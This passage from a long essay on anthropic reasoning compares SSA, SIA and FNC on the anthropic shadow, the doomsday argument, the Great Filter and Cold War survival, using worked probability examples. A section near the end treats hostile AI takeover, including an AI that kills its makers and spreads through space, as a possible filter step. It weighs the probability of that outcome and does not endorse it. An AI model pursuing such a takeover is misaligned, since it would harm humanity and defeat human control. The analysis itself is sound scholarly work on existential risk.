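This premise is harder to apply when the outcome affects the number of people. In the coin toss that creates ten people on heads and a hundred on tails, an occupant's credence in heads can match the chance of 1/2 either before or after she reads the 7 on her door. It can't match at both times, because reading the 7 multiplies the odds on heads by ten. A follower of SSA starts at 1/2 and ends at 10/11. Thomas would have her credence match the chance afterwards, when she knows which occupant she is, so it must have been 1/11 before. For the same reason, a follower of SSA can deny that Jill's credence in an eruption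 should match its chance. Learning that she is Jill would favour worlds where an early eruption was fatal, because they have fewer people.

Thomas responds that people's credences should match the known chances in normal situations. Otherwise, ordinary reasoning about a coin would depend on how the toss affects the world's population. He would "let the chips fall where they may" for someone who has no idea who or where she is.

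He had already developed the principle behind this in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021). That paper starts from David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that one should usually match one's credences to the known chances. The "usually" is needed partly because of words such as "I" and "this". Suppose Carlos and his twin Ramon are in two dark sheds, a coin toss decided which twin went in which, and each has forgotten which twin he is. Whichever twin he is and whichever shed this is, the chance that he would be in it was 1/2, but each is certain that he is in this shed.

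Thomas proposes that a person's credences should match the chances when their evidence picks out exactly one individual at one time in every world it allows. He objects to avoiding the problem by applying the principle only to people with no information about who or where they are, because the principle is meant to describe ordinary life, in which people do know such things.

Thomas tests the proposal on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whichever way it lands, and after tails they also erase her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday. If she learns that it is Monday, her evidence leaves one possible moment in each world, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. It should also be 1/2 if she learns that it is either Monday after heads or Tuesday after tails. The three possible awakenings must then be equally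 likely when she wakes, before she learns either of these things, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. Many philosophers reach this answer by assuming that she should treat Monday and Tuesday alike after tails, whereas Thomas derives it from the chances alone. Gallow (2023), in *Two-dimensional de se Chance Deference*, proposes a principle for matching credences to chances when people have lost track of time, which Thomas regards as similar to his own.

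The proposal also blocks the doomsday argument. Suppose there is an even chance that 100 billion or 100 quadrillion people will ever live, and someone learns that she is the 70 billionth. Her credence in early extinction should still be 1/2. This implies that before she learned her birth rank, she should have favoured the longer future by about a million to one. Thomas accepts this implication because someone with no idea who she is is already in a ridiculous position.

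SIA gives the same numbers in these cases, but Thomas does not rely on it. He doubts that existing can be evidence for anything, since a person may be able to know that she exists without any evidence. His argument for the face-value estimate is therefore distinct from SIA. But its premise isn't neutral between the principles, because a follower of SSA must reject it when the number of people depends on chance.

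A follower of SSA could reply, as Lewis did, that Beauty's credence should be 1/2 when she wakes, and that once she learns it is Monday, she has the kind of evidence that means her credence no longer has to match the chance. Thomas finds this hard to justify, because knowing that it is Monday seems so similar to knowing that it was Sunday. Others keep her credence at 1/2 throughout, but then she cannot update in the ordinary way when she learns the day.

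A stronger reply is that a person's evidence may never identify her uniquely, because a large enough universe may contain exact duplicates of her and everything she can see. Thomas imagines a long-future world made up of a million widely separated copies of the short-future population. An inhabitant could not tell from anything she observed which copy she belonged to, so on his view she should be extremely confident that she is in the long-future world. He accepts this conclusion, which is close to that of the presumptuous philosopher.

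The cancellation still holds if Jack has duplicates. For any P, the expected number of planets with exactly his record is proportional to Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏQᵏ, so weighting by the number of duplicates gives the same comparison between values of P as before.

The premise also doesn't give Jack the probability that each value of P had to begin with, only how likely eruptions are for each value. Thomas suggests that people who call two hypotheses equally likely are usually assuming that they know who they are. A follower of SSA can instead assume that they don't know who they are, and then penalize values of P that would produce many observers.

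### Objections from readers of the paper

Rose (2024) presented *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* on an online forum, where readers worked out how large this penalty could be. A contributor called trammell considered a planet that lasts at most two periods, with one observer in each. The chance of extinction after the first period is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two start out equally probable. An observer in the second period should give the higher risk a probability of about 36 per cent under both SSA and SIA, the same as under ordinary conditioning.

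Lukas Finnveden then added a second planet with the same risk. The answer stays at 36 per cent under SIA but rises to 39 per cent under SSA. If the risk is low, the other planet probably has a survivor too, and under SSA, the more observers there are, the less likely one is to be this particular observer.

Finnveden first described the difference between SSA and SIA as an anthropic shadow, but trammell replied that it came from the doomsday argument. The original argument for the shadow was that survival should lower the estimated risk less than a run of dry days lowers the estimated chance of rain, or not at all. In the two-planet example, SSA already gives the higher risk a probability of 57 per cent in the first period, before any survival. Survival then lowers it to 39 per cent, a larger fall than the one from 50 to 36 per cent under SIA. Finnveden found trammell's reply persuasive. He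 had also noted that the difference disappears if each planet independently has an even chance of being safe or dangerous. It also becomes very small if the reference class contains enough observers whose number does not depend on what happens on Earth.

A version of SSA can still produce the full shadow. *Against Anthropic Shadow* shows that this requires a very large number of inhabited planets and a reference class limited to observers at the same point in their planet's history. Some planets would then reach that point at almost any P, and everyone in the class would be on one of them, so their survival would not be evidence about P. But it is unclear what "the same point" would mean outside a simple model. It could be 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, 3.7 billion years after life begins, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants acquire language. According to trammell, nobody seems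 to have argued for such a class.

Scott Alexander raised the comparison with fine-tuning. He wrote that perhaps 99.9 per cent of planets cannot support life, and that finding ourselves on one that can would be a remarkable coincidence if our existence did not explain it. Observers therefore overestimate how common the conditions for life are, and he asked why they should not also underestimate how common the causes of extinction are.

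In reply, trammell argued that we shouldn't infer from Earth's history that most planets are hospitable, but that this history is good evidence that Earth is, both in its atmosphere and in how rarely it has deadly eruptions. The shadow argument depends on the claim that Earth may well be a hostile planet that has survived by luck and will soon suffer a catastrophe. Even on Alexander's own figure, that is unlikely in the 22-period example. If planets with a P of 1/2 outnumbered those with a P of 1/11 by 999 to 1, a surviving observer would be about 79 times as likely to be on a safer one.

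Alexander concluded that the shadow does not follow without unusual assumptions, though it might still hold with many planets and a peculiar reference class. He thought that anyone reasoning about anthropics had to accept such peculiarities. Crisford uses fine-tuning to argue against the shadow. Many people think that the apparent fine-tuning of physical constants for life is evidence for a multiverse. *Against Anthropic Shadow* points out that it could not be evidence for anything if our existence were never surprising, as the simplest defence of the shadow assumes. Moss doubted that fine-tuning and the shadow were similar enough for this to settle the matter.

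Will Howard objected that the face-value estimate would lead to bad decisions. He imagined a game in which a player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar, dies if it is red, and otherwise puts it back. Eventually she can choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 per cent risk of death. Everyone who reaches this choice has drawn only safe balls, so he argued that they would all be overconfident if they took their record at face value, and that they should keep their original estimate of the risk of drawing a red ball.

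He withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Suppose a thousand players draw from jars with 20 per cent red balls and another thousand from jars with 1 per cent, and each must survive ten draws to reach the choice. The average risk per draw at the start is 10.5 per cent, so players who kept to that estimate would take the fixed risk. But about 904 of the 1,012 players who reach the choice have the safer jar. About 981 of the 1,012 would survive another draw, compared with 911 if they took the fixed risk.

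## The view that every principle raises the risk still ahead

A record of past catastrophes covers only the hazards that existed in the past. Taken at face value, it may support the conclusion that deadly eruptions and impacts are about as rare as they look, but we can learn very little from it about dangers that arrive with new technology. Another argument addresses those dangers by starting from the absence of visible alien civilizations instead of the Earth's history. Rival anthropic principles seem to lead to the same conclusion from this evidence, that the risk still ahead of us is higher than we would otherwise think.

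The economist Robin Hanson set out the basis for this view in *The Great Filter* in 1998. Before dead matter can become a civilisation that spreads through space, life has to begin, intelligence has to evolve, and a civilisation has to advance from present technology to settling other stars. Hanson thought that small, self-reproducing machine intelligences might be able to travel between stars within a few centuries. In a later post, *Beware Future Filters*, he points out that we can see more than 10²⁰ stars that are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible civilisation. At least one of the steps must therefore be very hard. Together, the steps make up the Great Filter. If even a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead of us, our chance of spreading through space is below 1 per cent.

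Grace (2010), in the undergraduate thesis *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, applied SIA, SSA and FNC to this picture. She found that SIA and FNC reliably imply a larger risk ahead than people would otherwise estimate, and that SSA does too, except with some parameters. At most one of the three can be right, but Grace concluded that anyone confident that one of them is right should raise their estimate of extinction risk before settling which.

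### Two worlds with the same filter

Let a be the chance that a planet reaches our stage, and b the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to spread visibly. Then N planets produce Nab spreading civilisations on average. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, put N at perhaps 10²² for the observable universe. If the silence means that Nab is not much above 1, ab must be tiny, but that could be because a is small, b is small, or both are.

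Suppose the universe has a billion planets and ab is one in a billion. The hard step is either behind us or ahead of us.

| | Hard step behind | Hard step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching our stage (a) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of going on to spread (b) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| Average number of civilisations at our stage | 10 | 100 million |
| Average number that spread | 1 | 1 |

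The sky is equally likely to be silent in both worlds. Someone who gives them even odds puts our chance of spreading at about 5 per cent. If she accepts SIA, she weights each world by the number of civilisations she could belong to, which moves the odds to ten million to one in favour of the world where the hard step is ahead. Her estimate of our chance of spreading falls to about one in 50 million.

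The fall is so large because, when ab is fixed, the chance of spreading under SIA equals ab divided by the average of a under her initial probabilities. Even a small initial probability of an easy past makes that average much larger than ab. If she had started by giving the hard step ahead a probability of only 1 per cent, her chance of spreading would still be one in a million.

FNC leads to the same odds as SIA here, as it did in the coin toss. Neal, too, is somewhat pessimistic about humanity's prospects because of the absence of aliens, but he considers this conclusion milder than the doomsday argument and attributes it to the empirical evidence, not to anthropic reasoning. Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, calls this use of FNC self-undermining because it requires a universe without duplicate observers but strongly predicts one with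 many.

SIA cancels the ordinary doomsday argument, but it still produces a doomsday conclusion through the filter argument. Grace explains the difference in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. In the ordinary argument, exactly one person has a given birth rank whether the future is long or short, but in the filter argument, the number of people in our position differs between the worlds. SIA favours the world with more of them, and nothing cancels this.

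### Later observers and the reference class

Under SSA, a world gains probability when people in our position make up a larger share of the reference class. Civilisations that spread could have enormous populations, so a hard step ahead can raise our share a great deal. If a spreading civilisation in the two-world example has a trillion times as many observers as one at our stage, our stage makes up about one part in 100 billion of all observers when the hard step is behind us and about one part in 10,000 when it is ahead. The ratio is again ten million to one, as long as the reference class includes the later observers.

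Grace's first account of the argument, *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead*, uses a smaller model that makes it easy to compare different classes. Each world has three planets and three stages of life, and we are in the middle stage. One planet reaches the last stage in every world, but the other two may stop before the first stage, between the first and second, or between the second and third. The three worlds contain one, one and three civilisations at our stage, out of totals of three, five and seven. Grace works out the SIA result, and the same counts give the SSA results, in per cent:

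| Principle | Filter before the first stage | Filter just before our stage | Filter ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| SIA and FNC | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| SSA, all stages in the class | 35 | 21 | 45 |
| SSA, our stage and the later one | 29 | 29 | 43 |
| SSA, our stage and the earlier one | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| SSA, our stage only | 33 | 33 | 33 |

In this model, SSA never lowers the probability of a filter ahead, though it leaves that probability unchanged if the class contains only our own stage. But a slightly different pair of worlds reverses the result. Suppose that in the first world life hardly ever begins, but always leads to animals and then to a civilisation like ours. In the second, animals appear everywhere and a quarter of their planets reach our stage, after which almost every civilisation fails. Let the class contain only animals and people at our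 stage, with the same number of each on every planet where they appear. People at our stage then make up half the class in the first world and a fifth in the second, so SSA favours the first world, which has the safer future, by 2.5 to 1.

A follower of SSA therefore has strong reason to worry about the future mainly if she puts herself in the same reference class as the beings who might live then. The doomsday argument needs the same assumption, which Bostrom sees no obligation to make.

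### This planet or some planet

Grace did not include ordinary conditioning, whose result depends on what counts as the evidence. In the two-world example, the chance that this planet has observers is one in ten if the hard step is ahead and one in 100 million if it is behind. Taking this planet's observers as the evidence shifts the odds by ten million to one towards the hard step being ahead, just as SIA does. If the evidence is only that some planet has observers, the odds hardly change, because the chance of that is above 99.99 per cent in both worlds.

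An online discussion, *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, began with an objection based on how much we know about our planet. A person's knowledge of the Earth's chemistry, history and position fits only one planet in any region she could observe, however many alien civilisations there are. She therefore seems to have no reason to prefer a late filter to an early one.

The writer withdrew the objection when she realised that both hypotheses in this comparison already included her existence. Suppose there are four planets, and life arises on one of them if the filter is early and on all four if it is late. The chance that the Earth has life is then 1/4 if the filter is early and 1 if it is late. A reader gave another version, with a 25 per cent chance of life on Earth alone, 25 per cent at Alpha Centauri alone and 50 per cent at both. Once we know that the Earth has life, the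 probability that both do is two-thirds.

Verendel and Häggström leave our own existence out of their Bayesian analysis. They follow Bostrom's argument that every observer will find that her own species evolved, however rarely this happens, though they regard the question as open. They ask instead what finding life elsewhere would mean, since Hanson and Bostrom had called such a discovery bad news for humanity. Discovering one civilisation at our level multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by *a*. Counting the existence of observers on this planet has exactly the same effect, so their results also apply to someone who counts it.

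The discovery lowers the expected value of b if each step has an independent chance of success, spread evenly between 0 and 1. It also does so under a log-uniform prior, which gives each power of ten down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ the same probability and so gives more weight to very hard steps. But if all the steps are equally hard, so that a universe is either generally friendly or generally hostile to complexity, the discovery raises the expected value of b.

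This third result shows that Grace's argument needs more than a minimum total filter. Suppose a universe has a billion planets, and each planet must pass one step to produce observers and another to become visible. Both steps have the same chance of success, which is either one in 100,000 or one in a million. The sky is very likely to be silent either way. The existence of observers on this planet favours the easier universe by ten to one, and the step ahead is easier there too. An easy past implies a hard future only if ab, the chance of passing both steps, is roughly fixed, and the silence sets only an upper limit on ab.

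Verendel and Häggström find perfect correlation too extreme, although they show that the result still holds if one mixes in a little of the independent prior. The chemistry of the first cells and the engineering of starships seem unlikely to be difficult for the same reasons. If the correlation is weak, Grace's conclusion about the direction of the change is still reasonable for anyone who counts the observers on this planet as evidence.

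### How much the empty sky shows

The upper limit on ab is also disputed. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that we should not be surprised to see no other civilizations, because so little is known about the steps that led to us. Xu cites their suggestion that estimates of how often life begins are uncertain by more than 200 orders of magnitude. Since life may well be extremely rare, the absence of visible civilizations is only weak evidence for a hard step ahead.

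Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that civilisations are rare, a 10 per cent chance that they are common and spread visibly, and a 10 per cent chance that they are common and always stop at about our stage. The silence rules out the case in which they spread, but this raises the probability that they are common and stop only from 10 to 11 per cent. If "common" means ten million times as many civilisations as "rare", a follower of SIA who takes the silence into account favours "common and stop" over "rare" by more than a million to one. Wide uncertainty about the past supports this result, because it leaves a real chance that the past steps were easy. The filter argument still needs the silence, because without it she would have no reason to think that common civilisations stop instead of spreading.

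Hanson's later model of expanding civilisations weakens the inference from silence in another way. In that model, some civilisations spread fast and prevent new ones from arising in the space they fill. Observers like us can then appear only in regions that nobody has reached, and if the expansion is close to the speed of light, they will see little of it until it has almost reached them. The fact that our region is unfilled still limits our estimate of how often civilisations spread, but less tightly than if we could expect to see every one that does.

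Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applies SIA and SSA to that model. Among a million simulated worlds, the same one has the highest likelihood under both when SSA's reference class is observers in intelligent civilisations. In that world, planets must complete five hard steps with a mean completion time of 75 billion years. If that is the mean for each step, about one in 100 million planets with five billion years available would complete all five. A very hard past can therefore be compatible with SIA, though this is one simulated world and not an average over all of them.

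SIA may also favour slower expansion instead of a harder step ahead. Xu quotes an example from Olson and Ord in which someone thinks top expansion speeds of one-tenth and nine-tenths of the speed of light are equally likely. Under SIA, she should be 99.9 per cent sure of the lower speed, because it leaves room for about a thousand times as many civilisations at our stage. Another possibility is that life took about as long everywhere as it did here, in which case the galaxy could be full of civilisations that have not yet had time to spread. This coincidence is improbable to begin with, since planets form billions of years apart, but SIA raises its probability too.

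The size of the universe also matters. A universe with a hard past and ten million times as many planets would contain as many civilisations like ours as the one with the hard step ahead. This weakens the case for a hard step ahead only if we have some reason to link a hard past with a larger universe, but it does show that SIA favours larger universes. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) objects that SIA allows essentially no prior weight on a small universe. If the universe is infinite, every hypothesis implies infinitely many civilisations at our stage, and a follower of SIA needs another rule to compare the hypotheses.

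### Simulated observers

Xu's own objection is that SIA, if accepted, undermines Grace's conclusion. A civilisation that spread between galaxies might run detailed computer simulations of people at our stage. If it simulated a trillion times as many of them as there are in a universe where primitive civilisations keep failing, SIA would favour the simulations by a trillion to one. Doubts about whether simulated people would be conscious make little difference, because even a small chance that they would be leaves an enormous number of possible observers. Someone who accepts odds of ten million to one from SIA has no obvious reason to reject odds of a trillion to one.

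Xu concludes that SIA supports the view that we live in a simulation, but does not strongly support any view about filters in the world outside. This blocks the inference from SIA to a hard step for unsimulated civilisations in general, but it is less reassuring about our own future. If we assume that we are not in a simulation, we no longer count simulated people, and Grace's result holds again. If we are in one, it may well end before its inhabitants settle the stars, since simulating a whole galactic civilisation would take much more computation than simulating an early one.

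### Why the past record can still be sound

The filter argument is compatible with the conclusion that the past record needs no upward correction. On the view that Thomas defends, survival is evidence that past hazards were mild. Under SIA, our existence is evidence that the steps behind us were easy, for much the same reason. The extra risk follows only if we also assume that some step must be hard, and it applies to steps that nobody on Earth has yet taken.

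This also limits what the hard step could be. Suppose a billion years of life on Earth shows that the chance of a sterilising natural event is below 0.3 per cent per million years. If humanity takes ten thousand years to spread to other stars, the chance that such an event stops us in that time is below 0.003 per cent. A hazard that rare cannot explain why nearly every civilisation at our stage fails. The hard step would have to be something new, or something that new conditions have made far more dangerous.

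Hanson raises this problem in *Beware Future Filters*. Extrapolating from past wars and pandemics gives low odds that a future one will kill everybody, so he asks what large disaster could happen without smaller versions having happened already. His candidates include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change and a totalitarian state that ends growth. But a disaster that killed only humans might be a weak filter, because other primates or mammals could evolve intelligence again. Grace's argument made Hanson much keener on building refuges, but he still thought that almost all of the filter was probably behind us, perhaps at the origin of life. In the two-world example, a follower of SIA could believe this only if she started with odds of more than ten million to one against an easy past.

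A hard step ahead could also be something other than extinction. Hanson allows that our descendants might survive but always prevent anyone from leaving to colonise other stars. The sky would then look the same, so a small b is a stronger reason to expect that we won't spread than that we will die out.

### Whether AI takeover is a filter step

Grace argues in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* that a hostile AI that spreads through space cannot explain why we see no signs of other civilisations. A superintelligent AI would presumably be better than humans at settling other stars, so if civilisations often ended by producing one, we should see the results. The same applies to a repressive state that goes on to colonise space. It also applies to a disaster large enough to destroy the observable universe, since an earlier one would have destroyed us too. Neither the minimum filter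 nor SIA makes any of these risks more probable, and Grace concludes that, under SIA, AI is less of a concern relative to other existential risks than people would otherwise think.

The arithmetic supports a stronger conclusion than hers. The chance b is the chance that anything from Earth spreads visibly, including an AI that has killed its makers. In the two-world example, SIA lowers b from 5 per cent to one in 50 million, so the chance of a hostile AI that spreads can be no higher than that. Ordinary technical evidence about AI could hardly outweigh such a shift, so a follower of SIA would have to dismiss this danger almost regardless of what AI researchers found. This is a practical version of the presumptuous philosopher problem.

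The difficulty remains even if AIs expand at nearly the speed of light. We might not see one approaching, so a silent sky is weaker evidence against such expansion. But each expansion takes away places where civilisations like ours could arise, so SIA still counts against worlds where this happens often.

An AI that destroyed humanity and then broke down, or never left its planet, could be a filter step. So could a pandemic or a war that people caused with AI's help. To account for most of the filter, however, such outcomes would have to occur in nearly every civilisation, with hardly any AI ever spreading. Other proposed filters need a similar assumption. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that species at the top of their food chain evolve to have fewer offspring and eventually depopulate their planets. This would leave space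 empty only if their machines did not carry on without them.

Under SSA, the doomsday argument can still raise the probability of AI takeover, depending on the reference class. If the class contains only humans, a takeover that ends the species would leave fewer humans after us, making our place in the class less unusually early. If AIs also count as observers, a takeover that fills the galaxy with them would make our place far more unusually early, so SSA counts against it just as it counts against a long human future.

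## When the principles agree and when they part

Under SSA, an AI takeover can look more or less probable depending on who is in the reference class. The choice of class can also change what people should conclude from having survived a past danger, but only in some situations, which a Cold War example illustrates.

### One planet and one crisis

In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023), Jessica Taylor found that under SSA, in a universe with only one inhabited world, surviving the Cold War is evidence about how dangerous it was. She had expected SSA to support the argument, which people sometimes make, that survival shows nothing about the danger because nobody would have been left to observe the alternative.

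In her example, a cold war has a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone if the world's underlying risk is high and a 10 per cent chance if it is low. The four combinations of high or low risk, with or without a cold war, are equally likely. A billion people live before the time of the crisis, and another billion live after it unless a war has killed everyone.

Someone who lives after a cold war can rule out the worlds that never had one and the worlds where it was fatal. High-risk worlds with survivors had a prior probability of 1/4 × 1 per cent, and low-risk worlds with survivors had 1/4 × 90 per cent. SSA also weights each world by the share of its observers who are in her position. That share is one half in both, since a billion people live before the crisis and a billion after it. The odds are therefore 90 to 1 for low risk, and the probability of high risk falls from 50 per cent to 1.1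 per cent.

Under SIA, a world with a fatal war starts with half the weight of a world without one because it has half as many people, so the probability of high risk is 43.6 per cent before she knows which side of the crisis she is on. It still ends at 1.1 per cent once she learns she is after it, because every world that remains possible contains two billion people. FNC gives the same odds, since someone with her exact memories is 90 times as likely to exist if the risk is low. Ordinary conditioning also gives these odds, and because there is only one planet, it makes no difference whether she counts the survival of this planet or of some planet as her evidence.

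Taylor concludes from the example that, in general, SSA and SIA disagree only if the worlds still possible after the evidence have different populations. The particular numbers do not matter. If five billion people lived after the crisis instead of one billion, they would make up five-sixths of all observers in both remaining kinds of world, and the odds would still be 90 to 1.

She reports a separate argument from Michael Vassar. A nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, who would rebuild. If the risk were high, many people would live after at least one such war and could find evidence of it. Someone who thinks the world is very dangerous has to explain why we live before the first large nuclear exchange.

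### A hundred planets with the same risk

Readers who discussed the example with Taylor found a version in which the principles disagree. Suppose 100 inhabited planets each have a cold war, with the same unknown risk. If the risk is high, 99 planets die and one survives. If it is low, ten die and 90 survive.

The populations now differ, with 101 billion observers if the risk is high and 190 billion if it is low. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, the chance of living after the crisis is 1/101 if the risk is high and 90/190 if it is low, so the odds for low risk are about 48 to 1. Under SIA, the odds for low risk are already 190 to 101 before an observer knows when she lives. Learning that she lives after the crisis multiplies them by the same factor of about 48, to 90 to 1.

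If the reference class contains only people who live after the crisis, everyone in it has survived, whatever the risk was. Under SSA, survival is then no evidence about the risk and the odds stay even, which is the full anthropic shadow.

| Principle | Odds for low risk, one planet | Odds for low risk, 100 planets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditioning, this planet survived | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
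| Ordinary conditioning, some planet survived | 90 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| SIA | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| FNC | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| SSA, all observers | 90 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
| SSA, post-crisis observers only | 90 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Even with the narrow class, the full shadow appears only when there are many planets. The even odds for 100 planets rest on the assumption that exactly one survives if the risk is high. If each planet's fate is independent, high risk leaves a 37 per cent chance that none survives. An observer can rule that case out, so the odds in favour of low risk become 1.6 to 1. They are about 10 to 1 with ten planets and almost exactly even with a thousand.

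Taylor found the narrow class odd because of what it implies about later crises. Suppose there are 10,000 planets, and the survivors of the first crisis face a second with the same risk. If the risk is high, 100 planets enter the second crisis and one survives. If it is low, 9,000 enter and 8,100 survive. Someone whose class is everyone after the first crisis learns nothing from surviving the first, but surviving the second moves her odds to 48 to 1 in favor of low risk. The two crises are equally dangerous, and she treats them differently only because of where her class begins.

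One reader suggested a less arbitrary way to narrow the reference class, which is to include only people who think about anthropic reasoning. Most of them began doing so in the 1990s or later, after the Cold War had ended. If there are many planets, this class restores most of the anthropic shadow. But it leaves out nearly everyone who faced the danger, and what people think about has no obvious bearing on how likely their ancestors were to survive a war.

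### Dividing by the size of the reference class

The same calculation works for any record of catastrophes. Suppose a large number of planets share the same P. Let L(P) be the chance that a planet's observers survive and have one particular record, which is the likelihood behind the face-value estimate. Let R(P) be the expected number of people in the reference class. The number of people with that record is proportional to L(P), so their share of the class is proportional to L(P)/R(P). Under SSA, then,

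posterior for P ∝ prior for P × L(P) / R(P).

This is Neal's ratio of D to C, averaged over many planets. In the Cold War example, L is 90 times as large for the low risk as for the high risk, and R is 190/101 times as large. Dividing 90 by 190/101 gives the 48 to 1 ratio. Under SIA there is no division by R, so only the prior times L(P) remains.

The full shadow occurs when R(P) contains only people whose planets have lasted as long as ours. After n periods, their number is proportional to the chance of surviving all n, (1 − P + PQ)ⁿ. Dividing L(P) by this gives the worm's-eye likelihood, which leads to the survival-conditioned estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* interprets the division the same way, and sums up the many-planet result under SSA as the naive estimate of catastrophe frequency plus the doomsday argument.

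With a broad class, the correction can be small. Suppose that the class contains everyone who will ever live on these planets, that each planet's population stays the same size for as long as it survives, and that nothing else ever ends it. A planet loses its observers in each period with probability P(1 − Q), so it lasts for 1/[P(1 − Q)] periods on average, and R(P) is proportional to that. If the record shows k events in n periods, dividing by R(P) gives

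L(P) / R(P) ∝ Pᵏ⁺¹(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This is the likelihood of a record with one more event in one more period. Under SSA, the most likely value of P rises from k/n to (k + 1)/(n + 1). If a thousand periods contain no events, the most likely rate is then about one in a thousand instead of zero. If they contain 20 events, the estimate hardly changes.

At face value, the record of 22 periods with two traces favoured a P of 1/11 over 1/2 by about 5,200 to 1. Under SSA, it still favours 1/11 by about 940 to 1 with one reference class, but favours 1/2 by 15 to 1 with the class that produces the full shadow. The choice between two reference classes under SSA can therefore matter far more than the choice between SSA and SIA.

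### The face-value estimate as a floor

In all these cases, SSA raises the estimate or leaves it unchanged. This follows from the formula whenever a higher rate of catastrophe never enlarges the reference class. R(P) then falls or stays level as P rises, so dividing by it shifts probability towards higher rates or leaves it unchanged. Given the same prior, the probability that P exceeds any threshold is therefore at least as high under SSA as on the face-value calculation.

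SIA gives the face-value estimate. So does ordinary conditioning if the evidence is this planet's record, and so does FNC unless the universe is extremely large. Someone who doesn't know which of these principles is right can therefore still conclude that the risk is at least as high as the face-value estimate, given her prior and her model of the hazard. SSA by itself gives no comparable upper limit, because its answer depends on how fast the chosen class shrinks as P rises.

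The floor can fail for catastrophes that help to produce observers. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, discusses the claim that Earth had just the right amount of catastrophe. Mass extinctions open up ecological niches, so too little catastrophe might have left no room for new kinds of animals, while too much would have ended complex life or kept life microbial. In his account, humans would not have arisen if the Chicxulub asteroid, which was between 10 and 20 kilometres across, had been much smaller or much larger.

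Supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis take this as a sign that planets like ours are unusual. Ćirković objects that observers would find a suitable history of extinctions in their past wherever they lived, even if catastrophes were on average much less frequent than the Earth's record suggests. In this case, selection could make a record overstate the rate.

A small example shows how this affects the floor. Suppose every planet that has a large impact in some era goes on to produce observers, but only a tenth of the planets without one do. An observer finds an impact in her planet's past and compares a P of 1/2 with a P of 1/10. At face value, the impact favours the higher rate by 5 to 1. But out of 100 planets, 55 have observers at the higher rate and 19 at the lower. Of these, 50 of the 55 and 10 of the 19 had an impact, so under SSA the impact favours the higher rate by only 1.7 to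 1. If planets without an impact never produced observers, it would favour neither rate.

So whether the floor holds depends on whether more catastrophes would mean more observers overall. Impacts tens of millions of years ago could well have increased the number of observers, but it is hard to see how eruptions or wars that could have killed all humans in the last hundred thousand years would have done so.

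### Longer futures bring in the doomsday argument

The Cold War example assumes that every surviving planet has the same future, which is unlikely if the causes of high risk persist. A society that is bad at avoiding nuclear war may be just as bad at avoiding the next danger, whereas one that is good at it may last for a very long time.

Suppose again that there is only one planet. If its people survive the crisis, a billion more people live after it in the high-risk world and a trillion more in the low-risk world. An observer knows that she is among the first billion to live after the crisis. Those people make up half of all observers in the high-risk world and one in 1,001 in the low-risk world. Survival still favours low risk by 90 to 1, but under SSA her early position favours high risk by about 500 to 1. Together, they favour high risk by 5.6 to 1.

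Under SIA, the odds remain 90 to 1 for low risk. The worlds that are still possible now have very different populations, so Taylor's condition allows the principles to disagree. The disagreement comes entirely from the doomsday argument. It disappears if the reference class leaves out people who live later than the observer, and the odds on this one planet then return to 90 to 1.

The one-extra-event result depends on the same assumptions about the future. It holds if populations stay constant and the hazard is the only thing that can end them. If safe civilisations go on to settle thousands of planets, R(P) can rise much more steeply as P falls, and under SSA a reference class that includes those future people can outweigh a long record of survival. If something else would end most civilisations soon anyway, R(P) hardly depends on P, and the estimate reverts to the face-value one.

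### Shared rates and local rates

The 100 planets in the Cold War example share one unknown risk. The result changes if each planet has its own. Suppose each is equally likely to be high-risk or low-risk, independently of the others. On average, 50 planets are high-risk, of which 0.5 survive, and 50 are low-risk, of which 45 survive. About 90 of every 91 surviving planets are therefore low-risk.

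Under SSA, a surviving observer should therefore favour low risk by 90 to 1, even if her reference class contains only post-crisis observers. The size of that class is almost the same whatever her own planet's risk is, so dividing by it makes almost no difference. The anthropic shadow can appear only if many planets share the unknown risk.

In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin make this distinction for the doomsday argument. They start from inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. In most versions, the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations with every possible lifespan. Under SSA, we should then reason as if we were drawn from all their members.

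Suppose we know that half of all civilisations end after 200 billion people and half after 200 trillion. A random person is a thousand times as likely to belong to a long-lived civilisation, because those contain a thousand times as many people. But the share of people with a birth rank near ours is a thousand times smaller in a long-lived civilisation. The two factors cancel, so there is an even chance that our own civilisation will be short-lived. Knobe and colleagues conclude that our early position is no evidence about how long our civilisation in particular will last.

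Our early birth rank may still be evidence about civilisations in general. If we don't know whether nearly all civilisations are short-lived or nearly all are long-lived, SSA favours the view that nearly all are short-lived, and that applies to us as well. This is the universal doomsday argument. Neal describes the same pattern without assuming an infinite universe. The doomsday effect disappears if we know how the lifespans of intelligent species vary, and returns if we are unsure what a typical lifespan is.

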